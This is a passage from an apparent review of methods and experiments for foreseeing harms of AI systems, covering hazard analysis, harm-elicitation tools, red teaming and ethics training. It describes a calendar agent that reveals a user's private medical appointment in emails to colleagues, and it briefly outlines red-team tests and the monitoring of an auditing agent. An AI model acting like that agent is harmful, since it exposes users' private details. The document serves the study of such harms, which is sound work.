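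*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) tried STPA on a wider range of systems: a Dutch hospital's model for predicting sepsis in premature babies, a Canadian project to control insulin doses automatically, and, again, image generators. The lead author ran the analyses and consulted people who were building the systems. For the sepsis model, one hazard was that the training data might contain measurements that existed only because a doctor already suspected sepsis. A model trained on them would partly be detecting the doctor's suspicion, which defeats the purpose of an early warning.

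Another finding was that the diagram has to change if doctors' authority over the sepsis alarm changes, even though the software is identical. The alarm is advisory if doctors may ignore it, but if the hospital requires them to act on it, the alarm in effect controls what they do. Authority also matters for the appointment assistant, because a receptionist who may overrule it is a safeguard only if the practice allows time to do so.

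Rismani and colleagues argue that STPA supports accountability by tracing a harm back to whoever could have prevented it. In Bovens's terms, this is preparation for accountability, because a diagram can show who should answer for a harm but doesn't make them do so. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that the method's main weakness is that the result depends on the analyst. An analyst who leaves patients' relatives out of the diagram will find no hazards involving them. They suggest having several analysts with different backgrounds work separately and then compare their lists.

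### Trials on AI agents

STPA suits AI agents, which carry out tasks by using other software, because much of the danger comes from the combination of tools. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) worked through the example of an agent that resolves calendar clashes and can list events, change them and send emails. A user enters an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the reason in an email to the user's colleagues, even though there is no attacker and each tool works correctly.

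Doshi and colleagues started from what each person values, turned those values into possible losses, and derived rules such as a ban on sending private details to people not invited to the event. They then built a simplified mathematical model of the agent and had a program check every sequence of actions up to a certain length. The program quickly found leaks without the rules but none once they were added, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. This trial goes further than the others because the hazard led to a design change, though only in a model. The guarantee also depends on correct labels, since the rule can't protect an appointment that isn't marked as private.

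In another trial, reported in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), the developers of an AI tool for hazard analysis applied STPA to the tool itself. They found ways it could mislead its users, such as by emailing a report with unresolved errors or following a system description that someone had tampered with. A team that uses AI to look for hazards therefore also has to examine the AI tool.

Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, used severity levels adapted from FMEA and a military standard to sort problems in an early-stage auditing agent. They ran it 220 times on invented documents, some with deliberate errors. Their rules sent 243 serious findings to human reviewers and left 10,210 lesser ones to automatic tracking. Sorting by severity first avoids a problem with multiplying risk ratings, which can give a severe but rare hazard the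 same score as a mild but frequent one. But the monitors could not tell documents with deliberate errors from clean ones, because faults in how the agent's parts fitted together hid the difference. The short list sent to reviewers was therefore not evidence that the agent could do its job. Most of the authors work for a company in this business, and they recommend early monitoring, which their result supports.

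None of these trials involved a product in ordinary use or a development team other than the method's creators. They show that the steps can be carried out on agents, but it is unknown whether a busy team would find the same hazards.

### Writing scenarios

A scenario is a short story about how the system harms a particular person. The writer puts that person in a specific situation, follows events until the harm occurs, and then looks for the point where a different design would have changed the outcome.

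In one possible scenario for the appointment assistant, a care worker fills in the form for a man with dementia who cannot describe his pain, and writes that he is "not himself today". The assistant finds no symptom in the message and marks it routine. By the weekend, the man is in hospital with an infection. The medical practice could avoid this outcome by asking whether the writer is the patient and sending vague messages to a nurse.

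Scenarios are good for revealing hazards that depend on a person's circumstances, and people can use them without technical training. But a vivid story can make a rare event seem common, and writers tend to choose people they can easily imagine. Software can widen that choice. For example, the tool from Tang and colleagues uses a language model to turn each past incident into a story about the new product.

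When 21 people familiar with AI tried the tool, their diagrams and comments suggested that they considered a broader range of risks and used past incidents to justify their judgements. They also noticed that its eight original features covered the intended users but not vulnerable groups who might be harmed. Tang and colleagues added this feature and twelve others. A language model acting as judge then preferred the tool's choices to the simpler method's in 91.4% of comparisons, up from 86.2%. But the judge's new criteria came from the same user study as the new features, so the increase is not independent evidence of improvement. The users' complaint about the missing groups is more convincing, because the designers had overlooked them.

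### Consulting the people affected

Consultation replaces some of the guesswork about hazards with knowledge. A team identifies the people who will use the system and those it will affect without their using it, shows them something concrete while the design can still change, and asks what they would lose if the system went wrong. The team should record the answers, decide what to do about each, and report back to the people it consulted.

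At the practice, deaf patients might welcome an online form. Patients without internet access might point out that every same-day slot will be gone before they get through on the phone. Patients whom a doctor once scolded for wasting time might admit that they play down their symptoms. No analysis of the software would reveal this, and it affects whether the assistant receives accurate information.

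The artists' workshops in *Beyond the ML Model* show both the value and the limits of consultation. The 15 artists came from six countries, and their concerns about creativity, diversity and access helped determine which losses the analysts looked for. But Rismani and colleagues invited only artists who already used text-to-image models, which excluded those who refused to use them, perhaps because companies had trained the models on their work without asking. The final list of six losses included neither consent nor livelihood, although the paper mentions both in its background section. The analysis of training data also began only after the data had been collected. A careful study of these models' ethical hazards thus left out the most familiar ethical complaint about them, because of whom the researchers invited and where they set the boundary of their analysis.

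### Adversarial testing before release

In adversarial testing, often called red teaming, testers try to make the finished system do something it should not. They choose a forbidden result, try many inputs that are progressively harder to resist, and record how often each succeeds. The developers fix what they can, and the testers try again with new inputs in case the fixes only work on the old ones.

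A tester at the practice could take a message that clearly describes a heart attack and add "sorry to bother you, it's probably nothing". If the assistant then changes its answer to "routine", the team has a failure it can reproduce and measure. Another tester could play a patient with a mild rash who mentions chest pain to jump the queue.

How test results are summarised matters as much as which tests are chosen. In the leaked email addresses example, the average disclosure rate over the three tests is 45%. Galdon Clavell and colleagues instead grade the model on its worst result, because an average hides how quickly its defences fail. Their most serious rating starts at a 60% disclosure rate for personal data that a user typed into the conversation, but at 30% for data the model memorised in training, because the person concerned does not know about the exposure. These limits build an ethical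 judgement into a technical test, and another auditor could reasonably set them differently.

Testing provides stronger evidence than the other methods that a hazard is real, because someone has watched it happen, but it finds only what testers think of as a failure. Someone who tests only the assistant, one message at a time, will miss the case of the woman with appendicitis, whose problem arises in the booking program on the second day. Testers also won't know to check whether the phone line gets closed off if nobody has decided that this is a harm.

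### Which methods need an outsider

Consultation is the only method that requires outsiders by definition. Whether the other methods need them depends on what the team doesn't know and how much it wants the product to pass.

| Method | Can the team run it alone? | Where an outsider helps most |
|---|---|---|
| Lists and incident databases | Yes | Recognising which known harms apply in this setting |
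| FMEA | Yes, if it knows the process well | Challenging severity scores |
| STPA | Yes, with training and a view of the whole system | Guiding a first analysis and questioning its boundary |
| Scenario writing | Yes | Suggesting people the team would not think of |
| Consultation | No | The affected people are the source of the information |
| Adversarial testing | Partly | Trying attacks the builders did not anticipate, with no stake in the result |

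A nurse at the practice could correct many of the engineers' assumptions about symptoms, and a colleague from another project could attack the assistant, but neither can speak for patients who never use the form. In the 2022 interviews by Rismani and colleagues, a product manager observed that the people whose expertise a team needs usually aren't on it, so finding them, explaining the project and getting their help takes time and money. A team short of both will tend to choose methods it can run alone, which rely most on what the team already knows.

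## Experiments on whether guidance helps people foresee harms

Researchers have tested whether a little outside help, such as a story or a set of examples, can make up for what a team doesn't know. They ask people to list the harms an AI system could cause, help only some of them, and compare the lists, though it is hard to judge which list is better.

### Stories for developers who see no ethical problem

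People who volunteer for a study of AI ethics tend to care about the subject already. In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to reach people who did not. RAI stands for responsible AI, the industry's name for work on fairness, safety and similar concerns.

Nahar and colleagues began by observing a technology organisation that already had templates, training materials and a governance team that coached its staff. The data scientists did as little of this work as they could. One team filled in the templates afterwards, just to show clients that it had complied. When asked about possible concerns, one data scientist immediately said the project had none. The researchers suspect that news coverage had taught people to associate unfairness with race and gender, so a project that involved neither seemed safe.

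Their remedy was the "sticky story", a short account, written by a language model, of harm the developer's own system could cause. Each story should be concrete, severe, surprising, relevant and different from the others. In one example, software that schedules lift repairs learns that hardly anyone uses the accessible lift, so it keeps postponing that lift's maintenance. The one employee who depends on the lift is trapped in it for hours, even though the software has not malfunctioned.

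To find sceptical participants, Nahar and colleagues advertised a study of machine learning evaluation and screened out people with a strong interest in responsible AI. They recruited 31 practitioners, but the tool failed for two, leaving 29. Each participant analysed one of their own projects using two questions from Microsoft's impact assessment template, one about the unfair allocation of resources and opportunities and the other about output that stereotypes, demeans or erases social groups.

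Everyone answered one question without help. For the other, the researchers randomly gave participants either two sticky stories or two ordinary ones of similar length, which the same language model had written from a single instruction. The reported averages imply that 16 people read sticky stories and 13 read ordinary ones.

| Average per person | Ordinary stories | Sticky stories |
|---|---|---|
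| Minutes spent without stories | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes spent with stories | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Harms listed without stories | 1.46 | 1.31 |
| Harms listed with stories | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| New categories of harm added with stories | 0.31 | 1.38 |

Among participants who read stories, the sticky group spent twice as long on the task as the ordinary group and added more than four times as many new categories. Several readers of ordinary stories skimmed them or tried to submit them as their own answers, and one asked whether they could just copy and paste.

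One participant in the sticky group, who worked on code generation, spent two minutes on the unaided task and listed nothing. They called a story "very implausible" but later agreed that the system might work less well on non-English code. Five participants already advocated responsible AI, and the type of story made little difference to them. Five people are too few to prove anything, but the result fits the idea that vivid stories mainly help people who would otherwise not try.

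The task without stories always came first, so any change between tasks could also reflect practice or fatigue. Comparing the two groups avoids this problem because both did the tasks in the same order. But that comparison is between two kinds of story, so the experiment is better evidence that vivid stories beat bland ones than that they beat no stories. Participants also thought aloud while a researcher listened, which may have made them more diligent than they would be in their normal work.

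The study also doesn't show how many of the harms participants foresaw on their own. The tool is designed to pick stories about different kinds of harm, so someone who accepted both stories could add two categories without thinking of anything new. Nahar and colleagues didn't give participants a further task without stories, which would have shown whether they had learned to find such harms themselves.

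### Variety across a group

*Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested stories on 45 people, most of them students or professionals in computing. Each participant completed part of a model card for a consumer health product, describing at least two good uses and two bad ones. One product listens to and monitors older people with dementia around the clock. Fifteen participants had no story, 15 read one story about a benefit and one about a harm, and 15 discussed such stories with a panel of simulated experts.

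| | No story | Stories only | Stories and discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms listed by the group | 62 | 69 | 68 |
| Types of harm named | 7 | 10 | 17 |
| Share in the control group's three commonest types | 79% | 61% | 43% |
| Entropy | 2.33 | 2.93 | 3.70 |

The stories hardly changed the number of harms people foresaw, but they changed the variety. Without stories, nearly four-fifths of the harms were damage to health or well-being, loss of a service or benefit, or violations of privacy. Some types, such as cultural harms and economic loss, came up only in the discussion group.

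Zhao and colleagues summarise this variety with Shannon entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of all harms that belong to type *i*. H is zero if everybody names the same type and rises as the harms spread more evenly over more types. Raising 2 to the power H gives the number of equally common types that would produce the same entropy. That number is about 5 without stories, just under 8 with stories, and 13 with discussion.

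These figures are less exact than they look. Two people sorted the harms into types, and their agreement was only 0.44 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. Four of the 17 types in the discussion group were each mentioned only once, so a different coder could have classified those mentions differently and eliminated the types. The paper also reports test statistics in the hundreds, which are implausibly large for a study of 45 people. The calculation probably treated thousands of computer-generated resamples as if each were new evidence. The fall in the share of the three most common types is still large enough to take seriously.

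The discussion itself may not explain all of the improvement. It gave people about 15 more minutes to think about the product, and the simulated experts could name harms that participants then wrote down. Both story groups also saw five extra slides about using stories to think about harm.

Entropy here describes a whole group's answers, not each person's. The group without stories mentioned privacy violations 14 times, and the discussion group mentioned them 8 times. Stories may have led different people to different harms without broadening each person's list. That would help a team that pools its lists, but a developer working alone might only replace privacy with a rarer harm. Nahar and colleagues avoided this problem by counting new categories for each person.

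### Whether people improve once the help is gone

Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *FARSIGHT*, tested whether people who use the Farsight tool learn anything they can apply without it. Farsight is for people who prototype AI applications by writing prompts for a language model. It appears next to the prompt, shows news reports about related AI failures, and suggests possible uses, affected people and harms. Farsight builds on AHA!, an earlier framework that uses a language model to generate examples of harm. The developers of AHA! had evaluated it by interviewing responsible AI researchers.

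All 42 participants worked at Google. They first listed the harms of an email summariser without help. Then they examined a classifier of toxic text, using the full version of Farsight, a simpler version, or a document that combined existing guidance from Microsoft with a list of harm types. Fourteen people used each aid. Finally, all participants listed the harms of an article summariser without help.

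The average number of harms participants listed unaided rose by 2.42 after they used the full version of Farsight and by 3.00 after they used the simpler version, but fell by 0.14 after they used the document. These unaided lists are better evidence of learning than lists written with the tool open, because participants using Farsight could select harms that the language model had written for them.

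Wang and colleagues tested whether each change differed from zero, but not whether Farsight's gains were larger than the document's. A clear gain with only one aid doesn't by itself prove that the aids differ. The gap is large for lists of this kind, so a direct test might well have confirmed a difference. The last task also came soon after the training and involved a product much like the one in the first task, so nobody knows whether the improvement lasted or would carry over to a very different system.

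The aids also changed how participants thought, which is more interesting than the two or three extra harms. Before using any aid, most participants began with technical failures, such as a wrong summary. Afterwards, more of them asked who might use the feature and for what. The full version of Farsight did the most to get people to consider those who never use the product, harms that follow from other harms, and harms that occur even when the product works correctly, such as students cheating on their homework. People who start with technical failures are unlikely to think of that last kind of harm.

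*BLIP* is a searchable catalogue of the undesirable consequences of technology. According to *BLIP* (2024), computer science researchers who used the catalogue considered more consequences, and more varied ones, than those who relied on memory or an online search. All six researchers who then tried it on their own projects found several relevant consequences, taking less than 15 minutes on average.

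*Privy* (2025) reports a trial of a tool for writing privacy assessments. The 24 participants were AI practitioners with no expertise in privacy. Some used a version with a language model, and others used a version based on a template. The paper concludes that the tool helps non-experts write high-quality assessments. But both groups had help, so the comparison can't show how well they would have done without it.

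### Worked examples and copying

Guidance can also show people problems that others have already found. In *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 45 students looked for harmful behaviour in Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. They could open worked examples from experts, each with an explanation of whom the images harmed. Because the model already existed, the students were detecting harms, not predicting them.

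Students who viewed more examples reported more harms per prompt they tried. The correlation was 0.769, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Many students also said the examples helped them get started.

The correlation doesn't prove that the examples caused the extra reports. There was no group without examples, and students chose how many to open, so keen students may have both read more and searched harder. The measure could also create part of the pattern. Suppose two students each report four harms. One tries 20 prompts, for a rate of 20%. The other spends half the time reading examples, tries 10 prompts, and gets a rate of 40%. The examples would seem to have doubled the second student's success, although both students found the same number of harms.

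Deng and colleagues also found that heavy users of the examples often submitted direct variations on them. After viewing an example that compared "professional" with "unprofessional" hairstyles, one student immediately submitted reports comparing professional with unprofessional headshots. Another student viewed 27 examples and submitted nine reports, six of them relevant to the student's own identity. Applying an expert's method to one's own life is a good use of an example, but the correlation does not distinguish it from changing a word in the original.

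A better test would randomly assign students to receive no examples, a few or many. Raters who didn't know each student's group would then count only the findings that differed from every example.

### Why a longer list need not be a better one

The researchers measured the quality of lists in several ways, and a poor list can do well on most of them.

| Measure | Where it appears | How it can mislead |
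|---|---|---|
| Number of harms | Wang and colleagues; Nahar and colleagues | One harm counts several times if it affects several groups |
| Variety | Nahar and colleagues; Zhao and colleagues | A far-fetched harm in each category scores highly |
| Likelihood and severity | Wang and colleagues | Raters may know little about the setting |
| Specificity | Zhao and colleagues, through quotations | Invented details make a harm sound more real |
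| Time spent | Nahar and colleagues | Confusion looks like careful thought |

Wang and colleagues made the most serious attempt to judge quality. Seven people experienced in responsible AI, four of whom had co-written the paper, rated 989 harms without knowing which tool each one came from. The average likelihood and severity did not change significantly, and Wang and colleagues concluded that quality had stayed the same while the number of harms rose.

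But the raters hardly agreed with one another, with a kappa of 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. For example, three of them scored the likelihood that a wrong summary would damage a journalist's reputation at 1, 4 and 3 out of 4. Ratings this inconsistent could easily hide a real fall or improvement in quality.

The evidence on specificity is weaker still. Zhao and colleagues quote four participants to show that stories led people to describe harms to particular patients, such as someone with an allergy, and not just to "the patient". However, the paper's table places all four in the group that read no stories. This may be only a numbering error, but the quotations are the only evidence on specificity because nobody scored it across all the answers.

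A more convincing measure would compare predictions with what later happened. Suppose a news site released an article summariser two years ago, and five harms have since come to light. Researchers give the original description to people who have never heard of the product. One person lists four harms, three of which occurred, and another lists 12, four of which occurred. The longer list includes 80% of the five harms instead of 60%, but only a third of its entries were right, compared with three-quarters of those in the shorter one.

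Whether a long or short list is better depends on how serious a missed harm would be and how long a team needs to check each entry. A long list is worth the extra time if it helps the team foresee a death they would otherwise have missed, but not if they give up after the fifth entry. One Farsight participant warned that people have an "empathy quota", so more warnings without solutions might displace more useful work.

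This measure would also be flawed, because it would count a prediction as wrong if the company prevented the harm or if nobody reported it. But it would at least show whether people had foreseen anything, which the two story experiments and the Farsight study could not do.

### Whether guidance narrows attention

Examples can also make people stop looking elsewhere, an effect known as anchoring. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), participants tried to make an AI agent misbehave while another AI system suggested attacks. Participants without ideas found the suggestions useful, but those who already had a plan found them less useful. Six participants described being anchored, and one noticed that "after using a few AI prompts" their own attempts took on a similar style.

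In the image audit, about 69% of the tags students used for affected groups were race or gender. Stereotyping made up 56% of the tags for types of harm. The worked examples may have encouraged this, but students could also have arrived with race and gender in mind, and there was no comparison group without examples. The tool also showed which topics other students had neglected, and 12 of the 45 students said this pushed them towards less explored ones. One of them looked into disability for that reason.

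The story experiments seem to contradict the worry about anchoring, since their participants named more kinds of harm. The effect of examples most likely depends on which ones people see. Several similar examples suggest a pattern to imitate, while a surprising one can show people that their idea of harm was too narrow. Letting people write their own list before they see anyone else's probably also helps, because they can't lose an idea they have already written down. The experiments did not compare this order with the reverse.

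Even a varied set of examples covers only some kinds of harm. The sticky stories were about fairness, and so were the questions participants answered. A participant could have added several categories of unfairness and still overlooked that the system leaks personal data or flatters its users. To detect this narrowing, researchers would have to count the harms participants name that appear nowhere in the guidance, and check whether people with guidance name fewer of them than people without it. Neither story experiment reports such a count.

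### When a language model writes the guidance

Language models can quickly tailor guidance to a project. In a test by Nahar and colleagues, a sticky story took about 50 seconds to generate. But GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, wrote both the sticky stories and the ordinary ones that people skimmed, so using a model doesn't guarantee useful guidance.

The sticky and ordinary stories came from different instructions. The sticky-story tool works through combinations of harms and affected people, rejects predictable results, and rewrites the rest until they are concrete. GPT-4o, acting as judge, rated 78% of the sticky stories surprising, compared with 35% of the ordinary ones. It rated slightly fewer of them relevant (89% against 98%), partly because some were too dramatic. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a current one might write good ordinary stories from a single instruction.

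Farsight's suggestions also varied in quality. For a maths tutor, it sometimes suggested that scammers would use the product to explain complex investment schemes to their victims. Some participants dismissed this as unrealistic, while others thought that even a wrong suggestion helped them look beyond the obvious use. Developers who know the field can discard such suggestions quickly, but those who don't may waste time on them or, worse, stop trusting the good ones.

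People may also treat advice differently if they know it comes from AI. In *Guidance Source Matters*, Narechania, Endert and Sinha (2025) had people choose data for a business report and offered them suggestions labelled as coming from AI, a human expert or a group of analysts, or with no source given. In every case, seven suggestions were relevant and three were not. People who believed the advice came from AI reported greater benefit, but also more regret. The task did not involve harms, so the result only gives researchers a reason to test the label on guidance as well as its content.

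A larger concern is that many companies may use the same few models. If a model tends to omit a certain harm, that harm could be missing from all their lists, and each company might be reassured that the others hadn't listed it either. An experiment that studies one person at a time can't detect this. Human experts also miss harms, but a company that consults a charity or a trade union at least gets advice with different omissions.

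### From a list of harms to a changed system

These experiments give fairly good evidence that the right help can make people notice more harms, or more kinds of harm, within a single session. They are less informative about whether developers would record those harms at work. Participants wrote down what they noticed because the researchers asked them to, and they suffered no bad consequences for it. At work, recording a harm might delay a launch or create evidence for a lawsuit.

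There is a little evidence about changes to systems. Two months after the sticky-story sessions, Nahar and colleagues wrote to 25 of the 29 participants, and nine replied. All six who had read sticky stories described changes in how they worked, such as recruiting more varied people for data collection or checking data labels more strictly. One team had also rewritten a document, its terms and conditions, to set out its safeguards. None of the three who had read ordinary stories reported a concrete change, although one had passed on insights to a responsible AI team.

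People who had taken some action had more reason to reply, and nobody inspected their systems. In a proper test, researchers would give the help to randomly chosen product teams and then run the same checks on what every team released. This would take months, and companies would have to let outsiders test the products and publish the results even if the help had made no difference.

Participants did not have to defend their lists to anyone who could penalise them for an omission. Researchers could add this kind of accountability fairly easily, for example by telling half the participants that their employer's auditor would question them about the harms they had missed.

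## Evaluations of ethics codes, training and outside review panels

Few developers will ever have an auditor check which harms they missed. Professional bodies, universities and employers mostly rely on gentler guidance, such as codes of ethics, courses and workshops. Some research funders and conferences have gone further and given outsiders a say in funding or publication decisions. Most evaluations of these measures concern the third of the four steps, whether people change what they do or build, but researchers have usually relied on participants' own accounts of such changes and seldom checked them.

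### The ACM code experiment

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, has had a code of ethics since 1972 and presents it as a basis for ethical decisions. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether the code affects such decisions among 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers with at least five years' experience.

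Participants imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The others read that the ACM code was the backbone, saw a short version of it, and could open the full text in another tab. Everyone then responded to 11 scenarios by choosing one of two actions or answering "unsure". Seven of the scenarios came from questions developers had posted on an online forum.

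The code made no statistically significant difference in any scenario, for students or for professionals. Excluding two students who had hardly looked at the code did not change the result.

The code may have had no effect, or the study may have been too small to detect one. In one scenario about intellectual property, 71% of the professionals who had seen the code chose the first action, compared with 50% of those who hadn't. With 11 scenarios, a gap of that size can easily arise by chance, but it could also be real. In another scenario, the code had almost no room to improve the students' choices, because 94% of those without it already chose to stay late at the office rather than take data home on a personal hard drive.

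The comparison group had read that their new employer had "strong ethical standards", so the experiment tested what a code adds to a general appeal to ethics. Each scenario also gave participants a ready-made dilemma, so nobody had to notice one. The result is evidence of what people say they would do about a problem in ordinary software after a brief look at a code, and much weaker evidence of whether a code helps an AI team foresee a problem.

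The experiment repeated, with developers, a 1998 study of business students that had also found no effect. McNamara and colleagues published their materials so that others could run it again. In 2022, Corrêa and colleagues argued that ethical guidelines alone do not change professionals' decisions, and this was still the controlled experiment they described. They added that several other studies agree, but the wider evidence is more mixed. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies from other fields that found fewer unethical decisions where there was a code of ethics, and two that found no significant effect.

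A more encouraging side result came from a scenario resembling the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in diesel cars reduced emissions only during official tests. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal afterwards had agreed to write such software. Students who did not mention it were more likely to agree. Those who remembered the scandal may already have cared more about ethics. Still, the result fits the experiments with stories, in which a concrete case of harm held people's attention better than bland text.

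### A decision method that students had to use

Developers can ignore a code, but a course or an employer can require them to use a method. Vakkuri and Kemell (2019), in *Implementing AI Ethics in Practice*, studied five student teams at the University of Jyväskylä in Finland. Each team spent ten weeks designing a futuristic product and had to use RESOLVEDD, a nine-step procedure from business ethics for reaching and justifying a decision. The researchers interviewed the teams after the course.

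The students disliked the method. One team called it a burden that they remembered only "when we had already designed something". They did their real ethical thinking in ordinary group discussions and then fitted the results into the nine steps, much like the data scientists who filled in their templates afterwards to satisfy clients.

The requirement still led the teams to leave a written record of their decisions and reasons. One team discussed how people might misuse its product and decided to register it biometrically so that only the owner could use it. This is some evidence that a team recorded hazards and changed a design, though the product was only a concept. The method did not help with accountability. Teams were unsure who would answer for harm, and some passed the responsibility to the end user.

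Vakkuri and Kemell concluded that commitment to ethical design ends when the outside pressure ends, but they did not observe what happened once the pressure was gone. The course required every team to use the method, and the researchers did not follow the students into later projects. The conclusion is still plausible, because no team wanted to go on using the method.

They also concluded that the mere presence of an ethical tool makes developers more responsible. The study had no comparison group, so this effect is hard to separate from the effect of talking about ethics at all, and they left open whether another method would have worked as well. Vakkuri, Kemell and Abrahamsson (2019), in *Ethically Aligned Design*, reported on the same five projects, so their paper is not a second test.

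### Ethics teaching in computing courses

Many computing degrees now teach ethics, either as a separate course or as modules within technical courses. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research and reports that most evaluations of this teaching measure how satisfied students are or how aware of ethical problems they feel. At Harvard, for example, 85% of students agreed that a guest lecture on ethics had increased their interest in the subject.

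Two studies by Horton and colleagues, which the review also describes, measured attitudes more carefully, using a questionnaire about students' interest in ethics and confidence in dealing with ethical issues. First-year students' scores rose after one module. Adding more modules in the same semester did not increase their confidence further, and scores fell between semesters until another module restored them. Regular refreshers may therefore work better than one long course, at least for attitudes. But confidence is an unreliable measure of foresight, since a student who overlooks most hazards may still feel very confident.

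Abdalla and colleagues studied a real decision by surveying 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States about their job searches. Nearly all came from universities that taught some ethics. On average, respondents ranked pay first among six named considerations and ethical concerns last. About 65% had applied to at least one of five big technology companies.

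The survey then compared each person's concerns with the companies they had applied to. For instance, if someone objected to military uses of their work but had applied to a company with military contracts, the survey gave them examples of those contracts. Among respondents with this kind of conflict, 55% said the information made them less likely to apply.

Job applications are more informative than satisfaction scores because they reflect behavior, although these were self-reported. However, the study had no group without ethics teaching, so students might have cared even less without it. Applying to Amazon is also a poor guide to whether someone would notice an unfair feature once they worked there. This is especially true when jobs are scarce, because people may apply out of need (one respondent would accept an internship "from Satan" to avoid becoming homeless).

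Students in the survey also underestimated how concerned others in their field were. 22% said they would be strongly concerned about working for a company that violated people's privacy, but only 1% thought that people in their field generally felt that way. A developer with this mistaken impression might keep quiet about a problem that colleagues have also noticed. Teachers could correct the impression with little effort by running the survey in class and showing students the results.

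*Training Ethically Responsible AI Researchers* (Yuan, Vanea and colleagues, 2020) provides weaker evidence still. It describes a doctoral programme in health data science at Oxford, where students take three courses on ethics and data governance, then assess the ethical impact of their own projects. This seems a sensible way to teach, but the evidence for it consists of reflections by two second-year students, who wrote the paper with two of the people responsible for the training.

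### Moral exercises at work

Research on training for people already in work has similar gaps. *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (Crafa and Scantamburlo, 2025) describes structured discussions designed to improve the ethical judgement of people who oversee AI. The three pilots, all run in 2024, involved 13 employees of a digital services company in Milan, 20 people at a research workshop and 15 students.

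The Milan employees spent half a day considering the risks of an AI assistant that their company was testing for searching internal documents. Each person wrote down risks and recommendations and chose the most important. They took turns reading these aloud, without comment, while the others took notes. Small groups then ranked the recommendations. Some of the risks would not have appeared in any test of the assistant's accuracy. For example, employees might talk to one another less, or avoid asking the assistant certain questions because they thought the company was monitoring them.

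The employees rated the exercise 4.8 out of 5 for usefulness and 4.2 for stimulating ethical reflection. These scores measure satisfaction, and Crafa and Scantamburlo did not test anyone's judgement before and after the exercise or compare the group with colleagues who had simply discussed the assistant for four hours. The company used a report of the results to develop the assistant further, but the paper does not specify what it changed.

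The workshop and the student class used a shorter version without the final group ranking. The workshop participants, who already knew the field, tended to use stock phrases such as "human in the loop", perhaps because the fictional system they discussed would never affect them. In the class, one student would have put sustainability first, but the group concentrated on privacy. A method that favours shared concerns can miss a hazard that only one person has noticed. The full version includes an instruction to look for isolated concerns as well as popular ones, which is meant to prevent this.

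The table sorts the evidence on codes, methods and training by what the researchers measured.

| Evaluation | Satisfaction | Attitudes or intentions | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| McNamara and colleagues | No data | No significant difference in scenario choices | No data |
| Vakkuri and Kemell | Low | No wish to continue with the method | Written records and a few design decisions in student projects |
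| Abdalla and colleagues | No data | Ethical concerns last of six considerations | Job applications, as respondents reported them |
| Crafa and Scantamburlo | High | No comparison before and after | Company used the results, with unspecified changes |

None of these studies shows that training led a working team to build a less harmful system. This now matters in practice because EU law obliges employers to support AI literacy, and many will buy courses. An employer with enough teams could test a course by giving it to a randomly chosen half of them six months before the rest and comparing what the two groups release.

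### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

A review panel can respond to the details of a particular project, which a code or a general course cannot. American universities have institutional review boards to protect people who take part in research. But under federal rules, these boards should not consider the long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, and much AI research therefore escapes review. In *ESR*, Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) describe the Ethics and Society Review, a panel they set up at Stanford to fill this gap.

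Researchers who want a grant from Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, submit a statement with their proposal. They describe their project's risks to society, to groups within it and to the wider world, and explain how their design will reduce those risks. The organisers added the second part because early applicants tended to argue that the risks were unlikely. At least two members of a review panel, whose fields range from computer science to anthropology, comment on each proposal. If the reviewers have concerns, the researchers have to respond. The institute releases the money only after this process. The panel can recommend refusing a grant, but the institute makes the final decision.

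| First year of the review | Result |
|---|---|
| Proposals reviewed | 41 (6 large grants and 35 small ones) |
| Researchers had to respond to the panel | All 6 large grants and 10 of the 35 small ones |
| Researchers had to respond more than once | 3 small grants |
| Proposals the panel refused to support | None |
| Small grants for which the panel raised a new issue | 26 of 35 |
| Survey respondents who said the review had influenced their design | 58% (researchers from 23 of the 35 small grants replied) |
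| Interviewees who named a concrete change | 4 of 16 |

The new issues the panel raised on 26 of the 35 small grants are the best evidence here on whether outside review helps researchers notice hazards. The researchers may have known about some of these issues and left them out of a short statement, but the panel at least got them recorded. Among the large grants, for example, one team planned AI tutors that would learn to keep students engaged over the long term. The panel pointed out that such a tutor could do well by concentrating on the students most likely to stay and neglecting poorer students, who drop out more often.

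The evidence that designs changed is weaker. The 58% is imprecise because so few people replied, and Stanford University gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77%. Of the 16 people interviewed, four named a concrete change. One engineer's team was considering rebuilding its whole project around privacy, and another researcher had changed how the project worked with local experts. Six others expected the review to influence their projects but could not yet name a change, and five saw no effect. The remaining interviewee had already collected the data that the panel asked about.

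Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that they had no baseline and that a few researchers had applied for the grant because of the review. People from outside the panel and the funding programme conducted the interviews, which helps to reduce bias, but researchers who hope for another grant still have a reason to speak favourably of the review.

The panel also accepted promises that varied widely in strength. The AI tutor team agreed to design for classrooms with a teacher present and to test its system with diverse groups. Another team was developing sensors to detect stress at work, which employers could use for surveillance. At first, the team promised only to take privacy seriously. After the panel asked for specific design features and one of its chairs met the team, the researchers agreed to explain their privacy protections in every paper they published, although an employer who copies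 the technology can still leave those protections out.

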